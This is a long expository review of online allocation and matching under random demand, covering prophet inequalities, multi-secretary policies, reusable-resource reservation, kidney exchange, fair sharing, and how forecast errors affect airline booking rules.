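Knowing the probabilities changes the guarantees much more. In *Near-Optimal Bayesian Online Assortment of Reusable Resources*, Feng, Niazadeh and Saberi (2025) study rentals when the seller knows how likely each type of user is at each moment. Their rule's guarantee approaches 1 as the stock grows. It is about 0.92 with 1,000 units of every product, while a seller with no forecast can guarantee at most 0.632. Part of that difference comes from the benchmark, because they compare their rule with the online optimum, which is never higher than the hindsight optimum.

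## Proofs for random demand: how much planning ahead gains

An operator who knows the probabilities of future requests can plan for them, but even the best plan may earn far less than the operator could with hindsight. Suppose the operator has one car. A request worth 10 arrives now, and with probability 1% a request worth 1,000 arrives an hour later. Granting the car now earns 10, and holding it earns 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 on average. With hindsight, the operator would grant the larger request whenever it comes and the smaller one otherwise, earning 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 10 = 19.9 on average.

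The myopic policy earns 10, barely half of the hindsight optimum, but the welfare gap is zero because the best plan also earns 10.

### Half of hindsight: the prophet inequality

With one unit and independent requests, an operator who knows only the probabilities can always earn, on average, at least half as much as an operator with hindsight, even if every request has a different distribution. Krengel and Sucheston published this result in 1978. It is known as the prophet inequality, where the "prophet" is the operator with hindsight.

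A simple rule achieves this. Let M be the value of the best request that arrives, and let c be half of M's average. The operator grants the unit to the first request worth at least c.

To see why this earns at least c, let p be the chance that some request reaches the cutoff, and split the value of the granted request into c and the excess over c.

- The operator collects the c part with probability p, which contributes pc.
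- The unit is still free when any given request arrives with probability at least 1 − p, since that is the chance that it stays free to the end. Whether it is free depends only on earlier requests, so the operator collects at least a share 1 − p of all the excess over c that requests bring on average. The total excess is at least the excess of the best request alone, which averages at least 2c − c = c.

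The sum is at least pc + (1 − p)c = c. In the example, c is 9.95, so the rule grants the car to the request worth 10.

The guarantee improves with more stock. Besbes and colleagues cite a 2014 result by Alaei that an operator with k units can secure a share of 1 − 1/√(k + 3) of the hindsight optimum. This share is 0.5 for one unit, 0.9 for 97 and 0.99 for 9,997. Later papers have improved on this result.

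A guaranteed share can still leave a large operator with a large loss, because 1% of a large total is a large amount. Vera and Banerjee (2019) point out in *The Bayesian Prophet* that a fixed share allows the loss to grow in proportion to the number of requests. The best plans do much better on many problems.

### Single-use resources: making a new plan at every arrival

*Uniformly Bounded Regret in the Multi-Secretary Problem* (Arlotto and Gurvich, 2017) considers a manager who interviews n candidates one at a time, may hire up to k of them, and must decide on each one immediately. An airline that has k seats to sell and n customers has the same problem. The candidates' values are independent draws from a known list of possible values.

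Suppose that each request is worth 10 with probability 0.3, 4 with probability 0.4 and 1 with probability 0.3, and that the operator has half as many units as there will be requests. At each arrival, the operator goes through these steps:

1. Count the units left, b, and the requests still to come, t, including the present one.
2. Pretend that the future will be exactly average, with 0.3t requests worth 10, 0.4t worth 4 and 0.3t worth 1.
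3. Plan to serve these in order of value until the b units run out.
4. Grant the present request if the plan serves at least half of the requests with its value.
5. At the next arrival, start again with the new b and t.

Here this means checking the ratio b/t. The operator always grants a request worth 10, grants one worth 4 if b/t is at least 0.5, and grants one worth 1 if b/t is at least 0.85. Arlotto and Gurvich call this the Budget-Ratio policy. They set each cutoff midway between the share of requests worth more than the present one and the share worth at least as much, here (0.3 + 0.7)/2 = 0.5 and (0.7 + 1)/2 = 0.85.

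The policy keeps the ratio of remaining units to remaining arrivals near 0.5. Suppose a run of high-value requests leaves 43 units for the next 90 arrivals, a ratio of 0.48. The operator then refuses requests worth 4 and uses only about three units per ten arrivals, so the ratio returns to 0.5 after about ten arrivals. If the ratio rises above 0.5, the operator grants requests worth 4 and uses about seven units per ten arrivals, which brings the ratio back down.

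At a ratio of 0.5, granting a request worth 4 is as likely to be a mistake as refusing it. Suppose that 5 units are left for 10 requests. Granting the present request is a mistake if at least 5 of the other 9 turn out to be worth 10, and refusing it is a mistake if fewer than 5 of the other 9 are worth 4 or more. Each has a probability of 9.9%. This probability falls to 1.2% with 15 units for 30 requests, and to about 1 in 60,000 with 50 units for 100 requests. Early decisions are therefore almost never wrong, because enough requests remain to make up for them.

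Vera and Banerjee turn this into a general method of proof. They let an imaginary operator with hindsight follow the policy's decisions, and compensate it whenever it would have preferred a different one. The total compensation equals the policy's regret. In the example, granting a 4 by mistake loses 6, because a 10 goes unserved, and refusing a 4 by mistake loses 3, because the unit goes to a 1. The chance of a mistake falls so quickly as the number of remaining requests grows that the expected number of mistakes is below one, however long the problem lasts. The total regret therefore stays below 5.

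The table compares this with two simpler policies. The myopic policy grants every request until the units run out. The fixed plan uses the same probabilities but never updates. It grants every request worth 10, grants each one worth 4 with probability 1/2, and refuses those worth 1.

| Requests | Units | Hindsight | Loss, myopic | Loss, fixed plan | Loss, new plan at every arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
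| 100 | 50 | 380 | 135 | 15 | under 5 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 38,000 | 13,500 | 150 | under 5 |
| 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 3,800,000 | 1,350,000 | 1,500 | under 5 |

The myopic policy spends its units on the first half of the requests, which are worth 4.9 on average, and loses about 36% at every size. The fixed plan uses the right number of units on average, but the number varies by an amount proportional to the square root of n, so the plan sometimes runs out early and sometimes has units left over. Arlotto and Gurvich prove that every policy that fixes its decisions in advance has this problem, unless there are so few or so many units that the choice is easy.

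Most of the gain comes from having any sensible plan. With 10,000 requests, the fixed plan recovers almost 99% of what the myopic policy loses, and updating the plan recovers nearly all of the rest. The gain is 1.35 per request, so a forecast that costs 600 pays for itself within a single run of about 450 requests. This assumes the operator has only half the units it needs.

Vera and Banerjee extend the result to operators with many resources, such as an airline whose customers book several connecting flights. In step 3, the operator solves a linear programme that chooses how many requests of each type to serve, given the units left and the expected demand. The operator uses the solution to estimate how likely it is to regret each decision, and takes the one with the lowest estimate. For any finite list of request types, the regret does not depend on the number of requests or on the stock.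 The same holds when each agent can use any one of several resources, as with the van and the sedan. The arrival probabilities may change over time or depend on earlier arrivals, under mild conditions. Solving a linear programme at every arrival takes computing time, but there are substitutes that take less.

### Where the loss keeps growing

Regret stays bounded here, while the best plan's loss in the two-wave case with 800 periods grew with the square root of the problem's length, because the requests arrive in a different order. If requests worth 4 and 10 arrive mixed together, an operator who has granted too many 4s can refuse the next few. In the two-wave case, the low-value requests all come first, so by the time the operator finds out it has granted too many, there are none left to refuse.

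Rare values also weaken the bound. Arlotto and Gurvich describe an example by Kleinberg with 10,000 candidates, of whom 46% are worth 3, 2% are worth 2 and 52% are worth 1. With 4,700 positions, the manager should hire all the 3s and about half of the 2s. But the number of 3s has a standard deviation of about 50, and the manager expects to have only 100 positions left for the 2s. Even at the first interview, there is about a 2% chance that the 3s will fill every position. As the middle value gets rarer and the numbers of candidates and positions grow to match, the regret of even the best policy grows in inverse proportion to that value's probability.

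*The Multisecretary Problem with Continuous Valuations* (Bray, 2019) shows that regret grows with the logarithm of n when values can be any number in a range. The operator is then often unsure whether to serve a request near its cutoff, but a mistake there loses little value, because the request it should have served is worth nearly the same.

Besbes and colleagues found that the hard cases lie in between, where there are many values, clustered around gaps. One example is an online shop that chooses which warehouse ships each order, with customers in tens of thousands of postcodes separated by rivers, mountains and deserts. A cutoff near the edge of a gap is risky because the best cutoff in hindsight may lie on the other side, and serving the wrong request then loses at least the width of the gap in value. The regret grows as n to a power between 0 and 1/2, which depends on how the values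 are distributed around the gaps. To reduce this risk, they move the cutoff into the gap whenever it comes close to the edge.

In all these cases the regret grows at most about as fast as the square root of n, so it shrinks as a share of the total, while the myopic policy's regret does not.

### Reusable resources: what accepting everyone costs

Bray's model of N servers and two classes of customer is the simplest case with reusable units. Customers the operator doesn't accept leave at once. High-value customers arrive at a rate of λH per server per hour and are worth rH each, while low-value customers arrive at a rate of λL and are worth rL. A server completes μ customers per hour on average. The system is overloaded, meaning here that the servers could handle all the high-value customers but not all customers.

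Suppose high-value customers arrive at rate 0.6 and are worth 10 each, low-value customers arrive at rate 0.8 and are worth 4 each, and the service rate is 1. If customers came and went in a steady flow, the operator would serve all the high-value customers and fill the remaining capacity with low-value ones. It would earn 10 × 0.6 + 4 × (1 − 0.6) = 7.6 per server per hour.

A myopic operator accepts everyone while a server is free. In a large system the servers are nearly always busy, so the operator serves 1 customer per server per hour out of 1.4 who arrive, and turns away the same share of both classes, 1 − 1/1.4 = 28.6%. Each high-value customer it turns away leaves a server for a low-value one, which costs 10 − 4. The loss per server is

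(rH − rL) × λH × (1 − μ/(λH + λL)) = 6 × 0.6 × 0.286 = 1.03,

or about 13.5% of 7.6.

A planner keeps a few servers free for high-value customers, and accepts a low-value customer only if more than that number are free. This is Littlewood's rule applied to resources that become available again after use. In *Dynamic Allocation of Reusable Resources*, Xie, Gurvich and Küçükyavuz (2025) study a general version with many classes and several pools of resources. They cite proofs from 1969 and 1975 that a rule of this kind is optimal when all customers need a server for the same average time. The table uses the best number of reserved servers for each size, and gives each loss per hour relative to the steady flow.

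| Servers | Steady flow earns | Loss, accepting everyone | Servers to reserve | Loss, reserving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 760 | 117 | 5 | 29 |
| 10,000 | 76,000 | 10,300 | 13 | 65 |
| 1,000,000 | 7,600,000 | 1,029,000 | 22 | 101 |

The planner's loss grows with the logarithm of N, by about 36 each time the system becomes a hundred times larger. Xie and colleagues explain why. When only the reserved servers are free, the operator accepts only high-value customers, so free servers fill up at a rate of 0.6N per hour while busy ones become free at a rate of nearly N. Each additional reserved server therefore multiplies by about 0.6 the chance that a high-value customer finds every server busy. The number of high-value customers grows in proportion to N, so the operator has to reduce this chance to roughly 1/N, which takes about nine more reserved servers for every hundredfold increase in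 N. Each idle reserved server costs 4 an hour, which accounts for the increase of about 36.

They also prove that no policy can do better than logarithmic growth. A policy that accepts a fixed share of low-value customers at random does worse, because it ignores how many servers are free. With several pools of resources, one reservation per pool is enough, however many classes there are. If customers occupy a unit for different lengths of time, the operator ranks them by value per hour of use, so a week's rental for 100 ranks below a one-day rental for 20.

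These results require a clear overload. If the high-value customers alone would exactly fill the servers, the best policy's loss relative to the steady flow grows with the square root of N.

### What seeing ahead would add

The planner in the table knows the arrival rates but not the individual arrivals. Bray proves that the loss from volatility, which would remain even with hindsight, stays bounded as N grows, so the whole logarithmic increase comes from uncertainty. With 10,000 servers, the number of arrivals per hour has a standard deviation of more than 100, yet an operator with hindsight needs only a handful of idle servers to cope with it. This is possible because the operator turns away about 4,000 low-value customers every hour, and with hindsight it can accept exactly those who fill the gaps. Under Bray's policy, the operator accepts a low-value customer if refusing that customer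 and all later low-value ones would make the number of free servers climb to √N before falling to one.

Bray also proves that a lookahead window of the order of log(N)/N hours is enough to keep the loss bounded. The number of arrivals per hour is proportional to N, so this window covers about the next log N arrivals, up to a constant factor. That factor is very large in his theorem. With the rates used here, the proof requires a window of about 25,000 × log(N)/N hours, which is 23 hours (23 times the average service time) for 10,000 servers and about 21 minutes for a million. The theorem describes how the necessary window shrinks as a system grows, but a much shorter window may be enough for a real fleet.

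With 100 servers, reserving five earns about 88 an hour more than accepting everyone, and it requires knowing only the two arrival rates. Better forecasts could add at most another 29 an hour, even if they predicted every future arrival perfectly.

Bray contrasts this with the hiring problem, where the gain from foresight is bounded no matter how many positions there are. The hiring manager's risky decisions come near the end, when few candidates remain to make up for a mistake. A system with reusable units runs indefinitely, so the operator has to keep a reserve at all times.

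### Matching agents who can wait

Deciding on arrival can be close to optimal if an early grant takes nothing from anyone more valuable, as in kidney exchange. Two patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them can swap donors. The patient-donor pairs are both the agents and the resource, and they can wait. Exchange programmes must decide whether to match pairs as soon as possible or wait for more to arrive. Waiting could allow more matches, but patients stay on dialysis, and some drop out.

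Ashlagi, Nikzad and Strack (2019), in *Matching in Dynamic Imbalanced Markets*, model a large programme with two types of pair. Hard-to-match pairs are the majority and can swap only with easy-to-match pairs. The greedy policy matches a pair on arrival if it can. Since many hard-to-match pairs are always waiting, almost every easy-to-match pair swaps with one immediately. No policy can match more hard-to-match pairs, because each needs an easy-to-match partner. Greedy therefore makes as many matches as any other policy in a sufficiently large market, and keeps waiting times as short as possible.

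Batching does worse than greedy here. It loses at least a fraction of the agents whom greedy would match equal to half the batch length times the rate at which agents leave. If agents leave after a year on average, monthly batches lose at least 1/24, or about 4.2%, of those agents.

They also compare greedy with a patient policy, which waits until an agent is about to leave before looking for a partner. In a large market, the patient policy makes as many matches as greedy, but hard-to-match pairs wait longer. If there are twice as many hard-to-match pairs as easy ones, the hard-to-match pairs wait twice as long as under greedy. The patient policy also needs to know when agents are about to leave.

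The policies were also simulated on data from the US National Kidney Registry, which receives only about 360 pairs a year, far fewer than in the large market of the proofs. Greedy made 1.6% more transplants than monthly batching, and patients waited 23 days less. Because the simulations used real patients' data, they are stronger evidence than the model alone, but they are not a trial.

Patience can help in other markets. Ashlagi and colleagues cite a model by Akbarpour and co-authors in which all agents are alike and any two are compatible with the same small probability. In that model, the patient policy leaves far fewer agents unmatched than the greedy policy if the operator can see who is about to leave. Otherwise, greedy is again close to optimal.

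### Sharing out a stream of items

When a food bank distributes donations, the roles are reversed, with items arriving one at a time and the agents, such as local pantries, staying. The operator hands out each item as it comes, so there is no stock to run out. If the operator only wants the highest total value, it should give each item to whoever values it most, and planning ahead cannot raise the total.

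Planning may matter if the operator also cares about fairness. Yang, Kumar and Kroer (2026), in *Online Generalized-Mean Welfare Maximization*, measure welfare by a generalised mean of what each agent has received per item. A parameter sets the weight on fairness, and the measure ranges from the simple average, through the geometric mean, to one that depends almost entirely on the worst-off agent.

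Their greedy policy gives each item to the agent for whom it raises this mean the most at that moment. Suppose pantry A has received a total value of 9 and pantry B 2, and a donation arrives that is worth 3 to A and 1 to B. The geometric mean is the square root of the product of the two totals. Giving the donation to A makes the product 12 × 2 = 24, and giving it to B makes it 9 × 3 = 27, so B receives it even though A values it more.

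If each item is an independent draw from the same distribution, the greedy policy's average welfare after T items falls short of the hindsight optimum by about 1/T, up to logarithmic factors. The policy needs no forecast and never explicitly learns the distribution. An earlier algorithm by Balseiro and Xia does slightly better, but it must know the whole distribution in advance. Greedy doesn't need this knowledge because past items resemble future ones. An agent who has fallen behind has more to gain from the next item, so the policy keeps correcting imbalances.

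This fails if the items change over time. Suppose that both pantries can use every donation in the first half of the year, but only A can use those in the second half, and that each usable donation is worth 1. The greedy policy splits the first half equally, so A ends up with three quarters of all the donations. The geometric mean per donation is √(0.75 × 0.25) = 0.43. With hindsight, the operator would give the whole first half to B and the second half to A, for a mean of 0.5. The greedy policy therefore loses 13%, however many donations there are. The example has the same structure as the van and the sedan, and the greedy policy cannot foresee the order of arrival. Yang and colleagues note that without any information on how the items will change, every policy has a loss that doesn't shrink.

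*Online submodular welfare maximization* (2012) also shows how much independent draws from one distribution help. Items again go to agents who stay, and each agent gains less from another item the more it has already received. Greedy's guarantee rises from one half in the worst case to 1 − 1/e, or 63.2%, when the items are independent draws from one distribution, even if the operator doesn't know the distribution or the number of items. For some problems of this kind, no fast algorithm can guarantee more unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false.

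### Networks where matching on arrival falls short

Kidney exchange favours greedy policies because every match has the same value. When matches differ in value, a greedy policy has a weakness that no choice of priorities can remove. Suppose four classes of player arrive on a games platform, with one player a minute from each of classes 1 and 4 and two a minute from each of classes 2 and 3. Any two players can be paired unless they are from the same class or from classes 1 and 4. Pairing 1 with 2, or 3 with 4, is worth 10, and every other possible pairing is worth 4.

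The best long-run plan pairs every 1 with a 2 and every 4 with a 3, and lets the remaining 2s and 3s play each other. This earns 10 + 10 + 4 = 24 a minute. A greedy policy cannot follow this plan, because if a 1 is waiting alone when a 3 arrives, the policy has to pair them and earn 4, even though a 2 will probably arrive within the next minute.

Comte, Mathieu and colleagues prove this for networks in general in *Online Stochastic Matching* (2021). The long-run rates at which a policy makes each kind of match form a point in a many-sided region, and the total value is highest at one of the region's corners. At a corner, some kinds of match never happen. A greedy policy makes every kind of match from time to time, so its point always lies inside the region, not at a corner.

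In some networks, even a patient policy must sometimes make a poor match. In the example, the best plan always pairs a player from class 1 or 3 with a player from class 2 or 4. Both groups arrive at the same average rate, but random differences between them accumulate, so a policy that strictly followed the plan would build up ever longer queues. It can shorten them by occasionally matching two players from the same group, which makes for a poor game. Comte and colleagues prove that in such networks the operator can get as close as it likes to the best value, but only by making players wait longer.

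Most networks don't have this exact balance, and for them a little advance planning is enough. In *Optimal regret for dynamic matching with static priorities*, Kerimov, Qian and colleagues (2026) plan once for average demand and note which kinds of match the plan uses. The operator then makes only those matches, as soon as both agents are present, following a fixed order of preference among each class's possible partners. The operator only has to know which queues are empty. Regret stays bounded at all times, and the bound is smaller the further the plan is from a tie with another plan.

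This is consistent with the result of Comte and colleagues. Kerimov and colleagues' operator decides on arrival but refuses some matches it could make, which a greedy policy never does. The operator uses the forecast to work out the list of permitted matches, and needs to do this only once if the arrival rates don't change.

### Fixed priorities when agents give up

Saving an agent for a better match is riskier if agents leave at unpredictable times, because the agent may leave before being matched. *Dynamic Matching with Abandonment* (Arnosti, Niazadeh and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for any number of types. Agents of each type arrive at a known rate and, if unmatched, leave at a known rate. The benchmark is an operator who knows every arrival and departure in advance.

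They prove that fixed priorities always earn at least half as much as this operator. Each type has a ranked list of acceptable partners, and an arriving agent gets the highest-ranked partner who is waiting, or joins the pool if there is none. The best previous guarantee for the general problem was 0.192. No online policy can guarantee more than half, even if only one type of agent can wait. The prophet inequality has the same bound of one half, but here the market runs indefinitely.

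The rankings can come from one number per type, which estimates the future value lost by using a waiting agent of that type. The score of a match is its value minus the numbers of both agents. For example, a match worth 10 between agents with numbers 3 and 5 scores 2, while a match worth 6 between agents with numbers 1 and 1 scores 4, so the operator prefers the second. The operator rejects any match with a negative score. A computer can calculate the numbers in advance in a reasonable time, so the operator only has to compare scores when someone arrives.

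## Proofs and tests with imperfect forecasts

Most of the plans in the proofs for random demand do well because the operator knows the true probabilities. Real operators estimate these probabilities from past records, and their customers may have changed since. An operator deciding whether to pay for a forecast needs to know how wrong it can be before planning does worse than granting requests on arrival.

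### When a forecast does more harm than good

In the small case, the operator has two units and can hold one back from the early requests worth 4. Let p be the true probability that at least one request worth 10 comes later. Keeping one unit earns 4 + 10p on average, and granting both early earns 8, so keeping one is better only if p is above 0.4. An over-confident operator who puts p at 0.7 when it is 0.2 keeps the unit and earns 6 on average, 2 less than the myopic operator earns without a forecast.

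A large forecast error can also be harmless. An operator who estimates p at 0.7 is right to keep this unit whether the true p is 0.45 or 0.95. An error causes a loss only when the estimate and the true p are on opposite sides of 0.4. Wrongly keeping the unit then loses 4 − 10p, which is at most 4, and wrongly granting it loses 10p − 4, at most 6.

For a low value L and a high value H, the threshold is L/H. Over-forecasting can lose up to L per unit, and under-forecasting up to H − L. However, only over-forecasting can leave the operator worse off than a myopic one. An operator that under-forecasts keeps too few units, but each unit it keeps yields more on average than an early request would have.

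The table applies this to 100 units. At least 100 low-value requests arrive first, followed by high-value requests whose number averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10. The operator follows Littlewood's rule with the correct standard deviation but may have the wrong average.

| Forecast average | Welfare, values 4 and 10 | Welfare, values 8 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None (myopic) | 400 | 800 |
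| 30 | 596 | 844 |
| 40 | 644 | 863 |
| 50 (correct) | 661 | 872 |
| 60 | 643 | 853 |
| 70 | 608 | 798 |

When requests are worth 4 or 10, a forecast that is 20% off in either direction still achieves 93% of the gain over the myopic policy. Small errors do little harm because, near the best number of units to keep, keeping one more unit instead of granting it makes little difference. A 40% error loses three to four times as much value as a 20% error. Even an operator who refused every low-value request would earn 500, well above the 400 earned by the myopic policy.

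With values 8 and 10, the operator can gain much less from a forecast, at most 72. If the forecast is 40% too high, the operator does slightly worse than if it had granted everything on arrival. So the forecast has to be most accurate when there is least to gain from it.

### How little data is enough

The simplest forecast is that the next round will match the last one, so the operator keeps as many units as it would have needed last time. In the small case it keeps none, one or two units with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and earns 0.3 × 8 + 0.4 × 11 + 0.3 × 10 = 9.8 on average. With a record of only one past round, it therefore achieves 60% of the possible gain, though the worst-case cap earns 10.25 here without using any records.

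Copying works much better in larger problems. In the two-wave case with 800 periods and 300 units, the number of high-value requests last time differs from today's by about 11 on average, and each unit of difference lowers the total value by 1/2. The operator therefore loses about 5.6 relative to the hindsight optimum, while the best plan loses 4. Copying achieves a total value of about 244, compared with 246 for the best plan and 200 for the myopic policy, so one past run is enough to recover about 96% of the best plan's gain.

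Several papers from 2026 prove that this holds far more generally. In *Non-Stationary Online Resource Allocation* (Feng, Jiang and Wang, 2026), demand may change in any way from one period to the next, and the operator has one past request for each period. Each past request must come from the same probability distribution as today's request for that period. An operator who uses last Monday's requests to plan for this Monday therefore loses the guarantee if breaking news changes the pattern of demand.

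The operator in this model faces a limited number of request types, each using fixed amounts of several resources, while the value of a request varies within its type. It proceeds in three steps:

1. Estimate how values are distributed within each type.
2. Solve one plan for average demand, which gives the share of each type to serve.
3. Grant a request if its value falls in the top share for its type. If the plan is to serve 30% of a type, the operator grants the requests that rank in the top 30%.

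If the past record includes values, the regret against hindsight over T requests grows about as fast as √T, whatever the capacity. The best earlier result for several resources required large capacities, and its regret grew as T^(5/6). For a million requests, these rates give regrets on the order of 1,000 and 100,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

The problem is harder if the record contains only what people asked for and not how much they valued it. Suppose only leisure travellers book in the first half of the period and only business travellers in the second. The airline knows from its record how many business travellers to expect, but must decide how many seats to save for them before learning what any of them will pay. If it guesses wrong, its loss is proportional to the size of the problem. Feng and colleagues prove that no policy can avoid losses of this order in general.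 They rule out such cases by assuming that every type has at least some minimum chance of arriving, and then obtain a regret of order (log T)³. Ignoring constants, this is smaller than √T only beyond about 25 million requests, so the result matters more for theory than for most operators.

If each type of request has a known, fixed value, regret can stay bounded as the number of requests grows. Li and Zhang (2026) prove this in *A First-Order Learning Algorithm for Online Resource Allocation with Constant Regret* for an operator with one past record of arrivals, provided that capacity grows in proportion to the number of requests and every type has a minimum chance of arriving in each period. At 2 p.m., for example, the operator looks up which types arrived after 2 p.m. in the record and plans for the same mix.

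Their proof also specifies how good a forecast must be. From one period to the next, the forecast can change by at most a constant divided by the number of periods elapsed or remaining, whichever is smaller. It must also be close to the actual mix of the remaining requests and give the type that arrives next at least a fixed minimum probability. It may fail the last two conditions in some periods, as long as the expected number of failures does not grow with the length of the problem. A forecast that is always 10% too high fails in every period, so the proof does not cover it.

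The policy also did well in tests based on an online retailer's choice of warehouse for each order. On an instance with about 10^11 combinations of order type and action, its loss fell to 0.26% after 100 million requests, compared with 1.95% for an older method that adjusts a price for each resource. Demand followed the same distribution throughout these tests, so only the proof supports the guarantee for changing demand.

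Faw, Singla and Wang (2026), in *Online Allocation using Few Samples*, show that one past draw from each request's distribution is enough to secure a share 1 − ε of the hindsight optimum if each of the m resources has a capacity of order log(m/ε)/ε². Ignoring constants, ten resources would need about 460 units each for a 10% loss and about 69,000 each for a 1% loss. An earlier proof by Ghuge and co-authors needed a capacity that grew as 1/ε⁶. Even an operator who knows the true distributions needs a capacity of order log(m)/ε² in general, so full knowledge has little advantage over one draw from each distribution.

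The operator shuffles the past requests and runs a rule designed for randomly ordered requests on them, recording the rule's state before each one. When today's 57th request arrives, the operator applies the rule to it from the state recorded before the past 57th request. Today's earlier requests affect the decision only if a resource has run out. Since the two 57th requests come from the same distribution, today's total use of each resource ends up close to its use in the run on past requests.

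The method also works if the operator has past data for only a random fraction of the requests, but the required capacities are then multiplied by the inverse of that fraction. With data for one request in ten, the required capacity rises from 460 units to 4,600. In this version an adversary may choose the requests, as long as the sample is random. A lookahead window can't replace the random sample, because it shows only the next requests to arrive.

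### Using a forecast with a safeguard

An operator who cannot tell whether today resembles the past can use the forecast while limiting the loss if it is wrong. Balseiro and colleagues study this for airline bookings. Their forecast gives the expected number of customers at each fare among the highest-paying customers who would fill the plane, but not the order in which they arrive. They measure a rule's consistency, the share of the hindsight optimum it secures when the forecast is right, and its competitiveness, their name for the competitive ratio.

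Suppose there are 80 units, and the forecast is for 60 requests worth 10 and at least 20 worth 4. An operator who fully trusts the forecast grants at most 20 units to low-value requests. A higher limit lowers welfare if the forecast is right but raises it if the high-value requests never come. The table assumes that 80 low-value requests arrive first, which is the worst order.

| Limit on low-value grants | Welfare if forecast is right | Share of hindsight | Share secured on any sequence |
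|---|---|---|---|
| 80 (myopic) | 320 | 47% | 40% |
| 50 (best without a forecast) | 500 | 74% | 62.5% |
| 40 | 560 | 82% | 50% |
| 32 | 608 | 89% | 40% |
| 20 (full trust) | 680 | 100% | 25% |

With a limit of 32, the operator is guaranteed 89% of the hindsight optimum if the forecast is right and 40% whatever happens. The myopic policy also guarantees 40%, but using the forecast nearly doubles welfare on a day when the forecast is right. No rule that guarantees 40% in the worst case can improve on 89%, because it must grant at least 32 units on average when 80 low-value requests arrive, since those might be the only requests.

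A safeguard doesn't raise average welfare if the operator knows how often its forecast fails. Suppose the forecast is right with probability q, and otherwise no high-value request comes. Full trust yields 80 + 600q on average, a limit of 32 yields 128 + 480q, and the myopic policy yields 320. All three are equal at q = 0.4, the same threshold as in the small case. Full trust is best above that threshold, and the myopic policy is best below it. Intermediate limits are useful for operators who can't estimate q or can't risk a very bad day. Operators can also rely less on a forecast once it starts to fail, as Uber did.

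With three or more fares, a fixed set of limits can be too rigid. Balseiro and colleagues give an example, worked out here for 90 seats. The fares are far apart, say 1, 1,000 and 1,000,000, and the airline expects about 30 customers at the middle fare and 60 at the top. It wants to guarantee at least a third of the hindsight optimum whatever the demand. With fixed limits, it has to allow 30 seats for the lowest fare and 30 more for the middle one, in case either group fills the plane. That leaves 30 seats for the top fare, half the expected demand at that fare.

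A rule that can change its limits does better. After granting 30 seats at the lowest fare, it sells seats to only 10 of the first 30 middle-fare customers and saves 50 for the top fare. If more middle-fare customers come than expected, the airline concludes that the forecast was wrong and sells them 20 more seats. When the forecast is right, the rule serves 50 of the 60 top-fare customers, or 5/6 instead of 1/2.

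Cases as bad as this seem to be rare. In tests with 100 seats, fixed limits came within 1% of the best rule for most forecasts. Fixed limits also have a practical advantage. An airline that changes its limits may refuse a customer and later sell the same fare to someone else, which teaches customers to wait.

Welfare also declines gradually as the forecast gets worse. With fixed limits, the guarantee falls by at most twice the highest fare for each customer the forecast is off by. Balseiro and colleagues tested this with fares of 1, 2 and 4, drawing the number of customers at the two higher fares with a standard deviation of half the forecast. Over 1,000 draws for each of three forecasts, rules that used the forecast still earned more on average than the best cap set without one.

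### Fair sharing with one prediction per agent

Predictions can help even more when the operator cares about fairness. In the food bank example, the greedy policy lost 13% because it did not account for one pantry having no use for later donations. *Online Nash Social Welfare Maximization with Predictions* (Banerjee, Gkatzelis and colleagues, 2020) studies the worst case of this problem. Divisible items arrive one at a time, and an adversary chooses how much each item is worth to each of N agents. The objective is Nash welfare, the geometric mean of the total value each agent receives.

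Splitting every item equally among N agents guarantees 1/N of the hindsight optimum, which is 1% for 100 agents. Without predictions, no rule can do better by more than a constant factor. Myopic greedy has the same weakness because it gives too much to agents who have received little so far, even when they have hardly any use for the current item.

The remedy needs one prediction per agent, the total value the agent would get from receiving every item. The operator splits half of each item equally among the N agents and allocates the other half greedily. In the greedy step, it counts each agent as already having 1/(2N) of its predicted total, which is what the equal split will eventually give it. An agent who is sure to benefit later therefore no longer gets priority at the start just because it has received little so far.

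If the predictions are exact, this guarantees a share of at least 1/log(2N), or about 19% for 100 agents. Overestimates weaken the guarantee more than underestimates. It falls to about 13% if every prediction is ten times too low, and to about 2% if every prediction is ten times too high. Even with perfect predictions, the guaranteed share cannot be much better than 1/log N. If welfare is instead the worst-off agent's total, perfect predictions cannot guarantee more than a share of order 1/√N.

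On an ordinary instance, the equal split can lower the result by more than the predictions raise it. For the two pantries, the rule with perfect predictions achieves a geometric mean of 0.42 per donation, compared with 0.43 for myopic greedy and 0.5 with hindsight. The rule splits half of every later donation equally, so a quarter of the donation goes to the pantry that cannot use it.

### Forecast errors in simulated airlines

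Airline researchers have tested the effects of wrong forecasts by giving a booking rule one set of demand figures and simulating customers from another. Weatherford and Belobaba (2002) did this in *Revenue impacts of fare input and demand forecast accuracy* for several common rules that extend Littlewood's rule to many fares. They varied the expected demand, the average fare in each class and the spread of actual fares around that average. Errors in expected demand mattered most, and the spread of fares had no significant effect.

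They also found cases where a wrong forecast raised revenue. The rules are approximations, so an error in the forecast can offset an error in the rule. An airline that improves its forecast without changing its rule may therefore gain less than it expects.

Lee estimated in 1990 that a 10% more accurate forecast raises revenue on high-demand flights by 0.5% to 3%. The example with 100 units gives losses of a similar size. With values 4 and 10, a 10% error in the average reduces welfare by about 0.7%, and a 20% error reduces it by about 2.7%.

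In *Identifying and Responding to Outlier Demand in Revenue Management* (2019), Rennie, Cleophas and colleagues simulated a train or flight with 200 seats, seven fares from 175 to 400 and an average of 240 customers. The booking rule was always based on an average of 240, but on unusual days the actual average was 180, 210, 270 or 300. Surges and slumps of the same size had different effects on revenue. Noticing an unusual day in time and correcting the forecast raised revenue substantially. In practice, analysts usually do this by checking booking patterns by hand.

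How cautious a plan should be also depends on the quality of the forecast. When a cheap fare is open, some customers who would have paid more buy it instead. Airlines allow for this by subtracting a margin from each fare before comparing it with the opportunity cost of the seat. *Enhancing robustness to forecast errors in availability control for airline revenue management* (Gonçalves and Almada-Lobo, 2024) simulates a flight with 175 seats, an expected demand of 250 and five fares from 100 to 500. With a perfect forecast, the margin from the standard theory earned the most. With random errors of up to 10%, 20% and 30%, the best margin was 4%, 10% and 17% smaller, respectively.

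A smaller margin means selling more cheap seats, so the best rule gets closer to the myopic one as the forecast gets worse. Gonçalves and Almada-Lobo then varied demand, capacity, fares and errors across 1,440 settings. Forecast error affected the best margin more than any other factor, and consistent bias mattered more than random scatter.

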